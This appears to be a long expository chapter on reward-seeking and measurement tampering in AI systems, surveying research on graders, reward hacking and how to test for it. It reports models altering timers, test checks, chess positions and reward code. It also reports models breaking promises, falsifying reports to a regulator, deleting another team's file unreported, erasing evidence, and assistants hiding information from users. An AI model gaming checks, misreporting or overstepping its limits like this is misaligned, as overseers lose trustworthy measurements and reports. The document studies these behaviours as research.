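In these games, a human and an AI assistant have the same reward function, but only the human knows what it is, and each may see only part of the world. The assistant interferes with the human's observations if it could have taken another action that had the same effects and gave the human strictly more information. A signal contains strictly more information than another if someone could reproduce the second from the first, for instance by deleting part of it, but not the reverse.

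Sharing the human's goals can make an assistant more open. In one example, the assistant tries to install software and succeeds half the time. It can switch on a log that shows whether the installation worked. The human decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without the log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so the human should skip it and score 0. With the log, the human runs it only when the installation has worked, and averages 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches on the log, even though this reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal solution involves no interference.

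Private information can give the assistant a reason to interfere. Suppose a human asks for a list of available versions of a program and picks one to install. The assistant knows which versions will work with the rest of the system, but it cannot message the human. Its best option is to delete the incompatible versions from the list.

Taken by itself, each deletion removes information. But a human who knows the assistant's policy can learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which the full list does not show. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal solution never interferes when the assistant's whole policy is judged in this way. They also prove that the assistant doesn't need to delete anything if it can communicate freely with the human. In practice, messages take time to read and can be misunderstood, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to delete information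 to persist.

An assistant may also interfere to find out what someone wants. A person choosing between two computers of the same type does not reveal which type they prefer. The assistant can find out by making one of the computers look like another type, and use the answer when it later chooses for the person. This incentive also disappears if the person and the assistant can communicate freely.

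Human error can give an assistant another reason to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues model a human who is more likely to choose the better of two options when the difference between them is large. In their example, one setting of a program is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so a human with the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4. With one choice of the model's error rate, that human picks the better setting 98 per cent of the time. A human with the manual nearly always picks it when it is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. The average result is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant gets a better result by withholding the manual.

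They also simulated a game in which a human chooses among five products after the assistant has hidden some of them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only made the outcome worse. When it had more private information, it was worth hiding more products, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also keeps the human from using information that only the human has.

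None of these examples is measurement tampering, because the assistant gains nothing from a false report of success. A greenhouse controller might similarly remove a broken probe's reading from the gardener's display so that the gardener does not act on it. However, the display would look the same if the controller were hiding dry soil. The proofs assume that the assistant shares the human's goals, and the gardener may have no way to check whether the controller does. Emmons and colleagues suggest designing assistants that disclose any interference and let users override it. The gardener could then restore the reading and inspect the probe.

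## What reward training leaves in a system

Developers rarely write a large neural network's goal by hand, and they usually stop scoring the network before anyone uses it. Suppose a company trains a network on thousands of simulated greenhouses, scoring each day 1 if the probe reads "moist" and 0 if it reads "dry". The company then freezes the parameters and installs the network in a real greenhouse, where it receives no scores. If nothing in the simulation could interfere with the probe, the network may have come to aim at moist soil, at a "moist" reading, or at whatever the people scoring it would approve of. It may instead have no aim, only a habit of opening the valve when the reading drops. All of these would have received similar scores in training, but they could lead to different behaviour once the network finds a strip of metal it can use to interfere with the probe.

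### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* explains why a network need not come to aim at reward. When you go out for pizza with friends, the first bite releases reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. Those thoughts were about pizza and friends, so you become more inclined to pursue pizza and friends. If you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought instead, and after enough such meals you might come to pursue reward.

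Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot eventually works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but this would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and it would then put away less rubbish. That outcome is bad by the robot's current aims, so it leaves the button alone. For the same reason, an agent that judges the future by its present utility function refuses to swap that function for one that is easier to satisfy.

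Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that want reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always comes with reward. If the robot's target is always the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward.

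This reply is less comforting about sensors. In the simulated greenhouses, a "moist" reading always comes with reward, just as moist soil does, so the ambiguity between the distal and proximal hypotheses remains. Turner's argument gives no reason to expect a network to aim at the soil rather than the reading. A network that aims at readings is not a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, since it would go on pursuing them after the rewards had stopped, but it would still bridge the probe's contacts to get a "moist" reading.

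Turner limits the argument mainly to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. He accepts that AIXI, which is defined to maximise reward, would seize control of its reward. A robot might also press the button by accident early in training, and the reward would then make it more likely to press the button again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do.

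### The unfamiliar video game

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen recounts giving people who held this view the counterexample of the agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another. Cohen asked how it could do well without testing ideas about where reward comes from. They answered that it would do what people do, which is to start with expectations about what usually counts as success in a game and revise them while playing. Cohen replied that this is the same strategy described differently, because reward is the measure of success in these games.

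Cohen also argues that an agent that had learned this strategy in new games would try it in other settings and find that it works there too. A system that earns high rewards across many kinds of task would therefore have to be trying to earn them.

An agent probably can't master unfamiliar games without using the score as evidence. It is less clear that the agent would come to prefer a high score to whatever the score measures. People playing a new game also try to raise their score, but most don't edit the game's memory to do it, and they stop caring about the score when they stop playing. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer requires a preference for reward without the task, and an agent can be very good at inferring scoring rules without having that preference.

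A language model usually receives no score at run time, but it does receive things that accompanied the score in training, such as a folder of tests or a description of how someone will assess its work. A habit of working out what these require could persist after the rewards that produced it have stopped.

### Whether people are a fair comparison

Both sides also argue about the human case. Turner argues that people learn much of what they value, such as caring about dogs, through reinforcement learning in the brain, and that they then avoid hijacking their own reward because doing so would stop them caring about those things. If reinforcement learning rarely makes people devoted to reward, it need not do so in machines.

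Cohen objects that this treats the brain as if all its goals came from reinforcement learning. People feel attracted to others before any romantic touch, so past reward cannot have taught them the attraction. If genes set many of our goals directly, it makes sense that we don't pursue reward at all costs, and our behavior is weak evidence about an agent that learns its goals from reward alone. Cohen suspects that we even have instincts against some shortcuts to reward, such as the distaste most people feel at chewing food and spitting it out when they are already full.

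Cohen's opponents reasonably ask how genes could attach fear to the concept of death. A brain forms that concept during life, probably not in a predictable place, so the genome has no easy way to target it. Cohen grants that this looks hard, but points out that genes have evidently managed something similar for potential mates.

Despite the essay's title, Turner thinks that some people care about reward for its own sake. He also thinks that most people, if offered either pizza without the pleasure of eating it or the pleasure without the pizza, would choose the pleasure unless they were very hungry.

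Innate drives weaken the comparison with people, but language models also have concepts and tendencies before reward training begins. They acquire these by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, and rewards can then strengthen or weaken them.

Turner has changed his mind on this point. In 2022 he argued that a system would form other aims before it learned what reward was, so thoughts about reward would come too late to become its main motive. He withdrew that argument in 2025. A language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen such thoughts from the start. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, but still predicts that standard training alone will not produce it. That prediction would be wrong if, across varied tasks, a system chose a higher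 reward signal over task completion more than 70 per cent of the time and also tried to influence the signal itself. Finding an unintended way to pass a test would not disprove the prediction.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Behaviour in ordinary training can't show whether a model's goal is to please its grader or to do what its developers intended, because both goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The paper defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Unlike Turner's definition, this one requires the model to represent its grader but doesn't require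 it to be willing to give up the task for reward.

Reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts is simpler, but a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. The drawback of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is that the model may think it is being tested. GPT-5.5 did so when shown a conflict between grader and users, and it wrote its code the way the users wanted.

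Højmark and colleagues therefore taught the models false beliefs by training them further on invented documents. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, all set in a world where the belief is true. One set might describe an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks, and another might describe users who prefer double ones. One copy of the model trains on both sets, and another trains on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how an AI system responds, so the models have no behaviour to imitate.

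If *R* is the share of solutions that use single quotation marks, the measure is

*R*(grader prefers single, users prefer double) − *R*(grader prefers double, users prefer single).

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. (For most comparisons they convert the shares to log-odds, so that a change near 0 or 100 per cent doesn't look misleadingly small.)

The conflict between the two parties is essential because, in early trials where the documents described only one party's preferences, the models attributed those preferences to other parties too. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style.

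To check that the method doesn't simply find grader-pleasing in any model, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right party every time. It was less reliable for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this partly to the original model, which already leaned towards the grader. As a further control, some documents described invented EU laws on coding style, which a coding model has little reason to follow.

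### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, versions that OpenAI had saved between the early and late stages of a reinforcement-learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they made 36 copies with different beliefs, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law, in both directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

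Averaged over all tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, no matter which party it was in conflict with. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little across checkpoints.

Quotation marks are harmless, so a further experiment made honesty conflict with finishing the task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though it could complete its task only by using that tool.

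| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 at the late one. The late checkpoint's 9 per cent rate is no more reassuring than its 87 per cent rate, because the model usually kept its promise while believing that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, swapping the beliefs again made little difference early in training but a large difference late.

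The comparison between checkpoints is the strongest part of this evidence. If the documents about the grader were more convincing than those about users, that could inflate the result at any one checkpoint, but it would not easily explain a rise across checkpoints. Conflicts that left out the grader did not show a similar rise, as they should have if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. However, all four checkpoints come from one run of one model, most of the tasks are short, and on two of the four main sets of tasks the increase was smaller and the evidence for it mixed.

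In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a failure is hard to interpret, since they had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results. Olmo's training may not have made it seek reward, or it may not have adopted the false beliefs. Either way, the o3 result should not yet count as a general fact about reinforcement learning.

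Some support comes from models that had already learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing coding tests until they learned to edit the test files. When choosing between two ways of building a list in Python, the original gpt-oss-120b showed an average gap of 33 percentage points in favour of the option the grader liked, and the version that cheated showed a gap of 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so in gpt-oss-120b, at least, learning to tamper with one kind of test seems to have come with a broader tendency to do whatever a grader likes.

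### Why a trait spreads in training

If a model that wants to do the task scores as well as one that wants to please the grader, it is not obvious why training should make grader-pleasing more common. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in a share *p* of its attempts, and that these attempts score *A* on average while the others score *B*. In the simplest models of selection, each round of training changes *p* by an amount proportional to

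*p*(1 − *p*)(*A* − *B*).

Reward training doesn't push *p* up or down when both kinds of attempt score equally well. If attempts in which the model reasons about the grader score better, *p* rises, though slowly at first. With the same scoring advantage, *p* rises about 25 times faster when the model reasons this way in half its attempts than when it does so in one out of a hundred.

Varied training could give reasoning about the grader an advantage over habits specific to each task. Imagine a model that makes 1,000 attempts in training. It reasons about the grader in 5 per cent of them and relies on a task-specific habit in the rest. Suppose every approach improves with practice. If there is only one task, the model practises the habit 950 times and reasoning about the grader 50 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, it practises each habit fewer than 10 times but still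 practises reasoning about the grader 50 times, as long as what it learns about graders in one task helps with the others. With 19 tasks, reasoning about the grader and each habit get equal practice. If the model started by reasoning about the grader in only 0.5 per cent of attempts, it would take 199 tasks to make them equal.

*Physics of RL* explores a trade-off of this kind in a more developed toy model. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, even when it is very unlikely at the start. The boundary between cases where it becomes dominant and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

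Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four organisations have since tried to base such arguments on measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research reports that experiments in several training pipelines and models support the framework.

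That is good evidence that researchers can measure these pressures, but it doesn't show what happened to o3. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later points in one run, so they can't tell whether the variety of the training or just the amount was responsible. To find out, a developer would have to train similar models on more and less varied tasks and apply the belief test to each.

### After the rewards stop

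The belief experiments bear directly on systems that see no reward at run time, because the models received no score during the tests. They had learned from the invented documents by ordinary text prediction. The late o3 checkpoint still sought reward without a reward signal, keeping or breaking its promise according to what it believed a grader would reward.

It is less clear what such a model would do if it were sure nobody was grading it. Højmark and colleagues argue that the prospect of approval would no longer guide its behaviour. A model that had sought approval only to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to its parameters, would have no further reason to behave well. Their experiments cannot distinguish such a model from one that values approval for its own sake, and did not test models that believed they were ungraded.

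Models may also be unsure whether they are still in training. OpenAI found that by the end of this kind of training, some models reasoned about tests and graders so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were in training. Such a model might keep trying to please a grader for as long as people use it.

Reward-seeking is also only one of the motives that training might favour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of these motives and argues that reward-seeking is not special among them. One system might pursue its reward over a whole training episode, while another might pursue the return on a single action. Nobody calculates either number after training ends, so what the system does then depends on what it treats as the replacement.

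A system that wants approval will tamper with a measurement only if it expects tampering to make approval more likely. Suppose the greenhouse network wants the gardener's approval. With probability *q*, the gardener feels the soil and approves if it is moist. Otherwise, the gardener approves if the probe reads "moist". Watering wins approval with probability 0.9 in either case. Bridging the probe's contacts with metal wins it with probability 1 − 0.9*q*, which is higher only if *q* is below 1/9. So if the gardener checks by hand one day in five, the network waters the bed. A network that aims at the reading itself would bridge the contacts however often the gardener checked, unless the gardener was likely to remove the metal.

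Reward-seeking can also do harm without tampering. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise by using a forbidden tool to complete the task, but the tests it passed were accurate. The falsified reports were closer to measurement tampering, because a regulator relies on such reports to learn the facts.

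## Testing whether a system pursues the reading or the fact

Suppose the gardener finds a strip of metal across the probe's contacts. The network may have put it there to get a "moist" reading or to win approval, or dropped it by accident. The strip looks the same in each case, so finding it is weak evidence of the network's goal. An experimenter can learn more by changing what the strip would achieve and counting how often the network uses it.

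The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a task in which the reading and the fact can come apart.
2. Make tampering possible, and leave an honest way to do the task.
3. Vary what you tell the system about how the reading comes about and what people use it for.
4. Check the fact by a route the system cannot reach, such as a soil sample that the gardener takes by hand.
5. Compare how often the system tampers in each version.

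Step 2 includes an honest way to succeed because a system that cannot succeed may try things it otherwise wouldn't. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking exercise that a configuration error had made impossible. The model attempting it tried to get into the institute's own evaluation systems from a service on the open internet. The incident doesn't show what the model would have done with a task it could solve.

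### Changing how the reading comes about

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of test into a formal method. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they pick actions, if their actions affected the world differently. Its simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it meant to with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it heads right, and with probability 0.3 if it heads left.

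If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that knows about the change heads left. It also heads left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice now usually sends the mouse the wrong way. So the mouse adapts to how its choice affects its position, but it cares about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. The experimenter can show this by breaking the link between position and cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice. On this account, a system values something for its own sake if it still adapts to changes in how that thing comes about even when nothing else depends on that thing.

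The greenhouse needs this extra step because a controller can respond to changes in the probe without having the reading as its goal. A controller whose goal is moist soil may use the reading to decide whether to water again, and one whose goal is approval has a reason to influence whatever the gardener looks at. The experimenter therefore has the gardener ignore the reading and gives the controller no later choices, so that the reading affects nothing else. The strip makes the probe read "moist" in some runs and "dry" in others. A controller that has learned how this works and still lays the strip only when it produces "moist" is pursuing the reading itself.

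A similar test works for the soil. The experimenter moves the probe to another bed and has the gardener inspect only that one, so nothing depends on the soil in the first bed. The experimenter then swaps the valves that water the two beds. A controller that changes valves to keep watering the first bed is pursuing moist soil there.

These tests need a system that can adapt to the change. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires its heater to cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. Nor do they count most trained networks, whose parameters no longer change. They do count a network together with its training process, because training in a different environment would have produced a different network. For a small frozen network, then, the experimenter has to train a new copy for each version of the greenhouse, and the experiment tests what training produces.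 A language model can often adapt when someone tells it about the change, so the experimenter can use the same copy for every version.

The method is provably correct only under strong assumptions. The system must choose the best action in every version and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to set the links between variables at will. The experimenter also has to include the right variables. If the diagram leaves out the gardener's approval, the experimenter won't know to disconnect it from the reading, and a controller that pursues approval will seem to pursue the reading itself.

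*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method depends on an undefined term, "mechanism", meaning the variable that sets how one thing depends on others. Two ways of writing essentially the same causal model can then give different answers about whether it contains an agent. The paper also describes the method as theoretical rather than practical. The experiments reported below use parts of the idea informally.

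Kenton and colleagues also found a gap in using diagrams to analyse incentives. Everitt and colleagues had proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and their diagram showed no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers fit that model to past clicks, people's reactions to recommendations shape the model, and the recommender's policy still adapts to those reactions. A diagram of a greenhouse evaluator could have the same gap. The designer might draw an arrow from the soil to the score, but fit the evaluator's definition of "moist" to old probe readings. The diagram would then omit the probe's role in defining success.

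### Counting in the greenhouse

Suppose an experimenter runs a language model as the controller 100 times in each of three versions of the greenhouse. In every run the model either waters the bed or lays the strip, and watering succeeds as often as before. The counts are invented.

| What the experimenter tells the controller, truthfully | Runs in which it laid the strip | Runs with a "moist" reading | Runs with moist soil |
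|---|---|---|---|
| The strip makes the probe read "moist", and the gardener goes by the reading | 60 | 96 | 42 |
| The strip makes the probe read "moist", but the gardener feels the soil and never looks at the probe | 12 | 91 | 80 |
| The strip has no effect on the probe, and the gardener goes by the reading | 8 | 84 | 84 |

Judged by the readings alone, the first version went best. The soil samples put it last.

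In the third version, the strip cannot help the controller, so the 8 runs in which the controller lays it reflect clumsiness or idle experimentation. In the first version, where the strip works and the gardener relies on the probe, the controller lays it in 60 runs, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. In the second version, where the gardener feels the soil, the controller lays it in 12 runs. That is 4 more runs in 100 than in the third version, which could easily be chance. This controller seems to pursue approval. One that pursued the reading for its own sake would lay the strip about as often in the second version as in the first, and one that pursued moist soil would lay it about 8 times in all three.

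Without the third version, the experimenter would have mistaken some incompetence for tampering. Incompetence can also hide a motive to tamper, because a controller that doesn't know what the strip does will leave it alone whatever its goal. This is one reason to explain the strip to the controller and to count failed attempts to tamper as well as successful ones.

Ambiguous instructions are another problem. If the experimenter wrote "get the probe to read moist by evening", the agent may only have been obeying in the 60 runs. The experimenter can test this by repeating the first version with an instruction that makes moist soil the goal and describes the reading as a guide to it. If the number of runs with tampering then fell to 15, the original wording had caused most of the tampering.

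A controller that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, or may treat the test as a puzzle in which any trick is fair. Suppose it laid the strip in 60 of 100 runs. Its rate in a real greenhouse could be 100 per cent if it behaved well in the other 40 only because it recognised the test, or zero if it laid the strip only because it took those 60 runs for a puzzle. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to try to reduce this ambiguity.

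### Altered timers and scores

Every system in the following cases learned partly from rewards, even if it received none during the test. The cases therefore show what can happen after rewards stop, but not what an agent would do if no reward had ever shaped it. The closest thing to a test of such an agent is the simulation by Majha and colleagues, in which planners with a hand-written goal went to a tile that made them see gold everywhere.

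METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes some of the clearest cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 programming and AI research tasks. In a task scored on a program's speed, o3 interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time. In other tasks, it changed the check that compared its answer with the correct one so that the check always found a match, or replaced the program that judged its solutions with one that always reported success.

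o3 had received rewards in training but received none for its scores in these tests. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that o3 learned to cheat for reward in training and carried this over to tasks that resembled its training.

o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one collection of tasks, more than 43 times as often on another, and in every run of one task. In the second collection, the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have prompted it to look for a way round it. But those tasks may have been harder, and METR ran them with different software around the model, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

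METR varied the instructions on one task, with 20 runs of each wording, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 46 to 88 per cent. METR adds that the model may have found the stakes contrived.

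Misunderstanding probably does not explain cases like these. After o3 produced one of its cheating plans, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Other cases are harder to classify. METR left one task out of its counts because models often used forbidden operations and might have forgotten the rules. On another task, o3 often tried to read stored answers that did not exist. METR counted this as cheating because training might have instilled it, and it does look more like a habit than a plan suited to the task.

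These tests show that o3 would tamper with a measurement when it could. They do not show whether it was pursuing the score, approval or neither, because METR did not include a version in which tampering left the score unchanged, or one in which nobody would use the score.

A system can also tamper with the record of its work instead of the score. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a later METR study in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code that erased evidence of how it reached its result.

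### Telling systems how people will judge their work

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to the third step of the procedure. Vaid preregistered 17 experiments, which involved 20,111 agents running on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Cheating meant passing an automated check without doing the task properly. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy.

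Vaid then showed agents a teammate's cheat and changed only the label on it. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and most also copied one labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated anyway. The effect of the labels is consistent with agents seeking acceptance, but an agent that sought only acceptance would have little reason to copy a cheat it had just seen rejected, so imitation probably explains part of the result. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

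These models had finished training, so they received no reward during the experiments. The word "accepted" in a prompt was enough to produce behaviour that looks like working for a score.

Instructions had a much larger effect in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) than in METR's tests. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under each of three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. The strictest prompt, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more when told not to.

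Much of this cheating consisted of finding published solutions or reading the answer from the evaluation software. A model that does this submits a correct answer it didn't work out, but it leaves the check intact. That misleads people about the model's ability, but it is not measurement tampering.

AISI likewise uses a broad definition, which covers any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut. It found that every model it checked tried to cheat. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) puts the scale at 475 runs for each of five models. These models, too, had finished training. When AISI asked them about their conduct, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time and often as allowed, possibly through genuine misunderstanding. Many also did not mention it in their written reasoning. Asking the model therefore can't replace an independent check of the facts.

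### A chess position and a reward file

People often cite a 2025 experiment in arguments about tampering. Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess engine, and some models altered the stored position of the pieces instead of outplaying the engine. The models had received rewards in training but got none during the games.

It is debatable whether this was tampering with a measurement. If the stored position is a record of the game, the models falsified the record. But a game inside a computer may be only that stored position, in which case they changed the game itself, against its rules. The instruction to win did not distinguish between the record and the game.

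Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined the validity of the chess study and 18 others in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They judged that the chess study measured what it set out to measure reasonably well, but they were more cautious about its coverage and about whether its results would carry over to ordinary use. They cited questionable prompting, an imprecise definition of the behaviour and little variation in the prompts.

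In the other experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. They then put it in a new setting where it could edit the code that computed its own reward, which nobody had trained it to do. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. Rewards on the earlier tasks had shaped the model, and the new setting had a reward it could change, but the researchers did not train the model on the results from that setting.

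Uuk and colleagues consider it important that neither retraining the model to stop gaming the earlier tasks nor training it to be harmless eliminated the tampering. They also point out that a deliberate series of gameable tasks may not resemble ordinary training. They rate the overall evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour.

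That assessment covers studies Uuk and colleagues had found by August 2025. The 2026 experiments have since made it hard to doubt that finished models cheat even without being trained on a special series of tasks. The rate of one in 730 is mainly of historical interest, because it comes from one unusual training process and a model developers have long since surpassed.

### Rates that cover more than measurements

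Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that scores ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All of these models had finished training when Gray Swan tested them.

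These figures cover more than measurement tampering, so a model could in principle have a high rate on this test without ever altering a measurement. Faisal explains that they also count agents that reach a goal in a way that undermines it, or that cross a boundary they should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The space was free afterwards, so any measurement of free space would have been accurate.

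All the models face the same scenarios, so the opportunity to cheat can't by itself explain why one model cheats in most runs and another almost never does. AISI also found no clear trend with capability, and suggests that the details of each model's training matter a great deal.

Reports from ordinary use avoid the problem of systems recognising that they are being tested. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 45 of them as tampering with tests and 87 as faking a metric. Nobody has verified the complaints, and nobody knows how many uses produced none, so they can't show how often tampering happens. They suggest that it happens outside laboratories, and that users complain far more often about other things, such as agents doing more than the user wanted.

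### Agents that rewrite their own software

Some agents improve themselves by rewriting their harness, the software that runs a language model's tools, manages its memory and controls the order of its work. A program tests each new version and selects which ones to keep. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined published records from four such systems and one automated research system. In one example, two lines hidden among useful changes replaced the recorded accuracy with a perfect score.

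The auditor, a language model, flagged at least one problem in 18.3 to 84.6 per cent of rounds, depending on the system. In two of the systems, problems from the first ten rounds were still present in the best agent after 80 to 100 rounds.

These figures depend on how reliable the auditor is. To measure this, Wang and colleagues planted harmful edits in real records and paired each with a harmless edit in the same place. The auditor found 74.9 per cent of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. False flags add up because one round can contain many edits. If a round contained ten harmless edits like the planted ones, and the auditor's mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one about 48 per cent of the time. Most real harmless edits are probably easier to recognise than ones designed to resemble tampering, so the actual false-flag rate is likely to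 be lower. Missed harmful edits bias the figures in the opposite direction.

The labels also cover many problems other than false measurements, such as exceeding permissions, losing track of where a result came from, and leaving out required parts of a test. They exclude intent by design, so a careless bug counts as much as a deliberate falsification.

Developers had trained the underlying language models partly with rewards, but no reward changed the models' parameters while they rewrote the harness. Instead, a score determined which version of the harness was kept. If a bug inflates the score, the program may keep it and build on it, even if the model that wrote it was trying to improve the agent. The complete system can therefore accumulate false measurements even if no part of it pursues a high reading. To distinguish this from a model that does pursue a high reading, a researcher could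 tell the model that the score will play no part in choosing the next version and see whether it keeps making edits that inflate the score.

### An action that resets the signal

In the remaining experiment, reward was present throughout, and the agents could alter part of it. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, gave agents in small grid worlds a reward for completing a task and an additional "intrinsic" reward for satisfying built-in needs. There were four needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing something. Each need had a level *h* between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, and a weight *w*. The drive was

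V = Σ *wh*², summed over the four needs,

and the intrinsic reward at each step was the amount by which V fell.

Metoyer used an automated search to try many combinations of weights, amounts of relief and rates at which needs grow back, and kept one that helped agents learn two training tasks. That combination also helped them on a third task that the search had not used. The remaining question was whether a reward found this way would resist an exploit that was absent from the search.

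The exploit was a free action that reset all four needs to zero. With the weights the search had found, using it at the start of an episode earns (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) × 0.5², or about 0.64, which is the maximum intrinsic reward for an episode. Metoyer therefore predicted before the test that learning would collapse. Twenty new agents then trained with the reset action and twenty without it, each from a different random seed, on a task that involved fetching a key and opening a door.

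| Result | Reset action does nothing | Reset action works |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average success rate over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Average intrinsic reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Steps spent on the reset action in the last tenth of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

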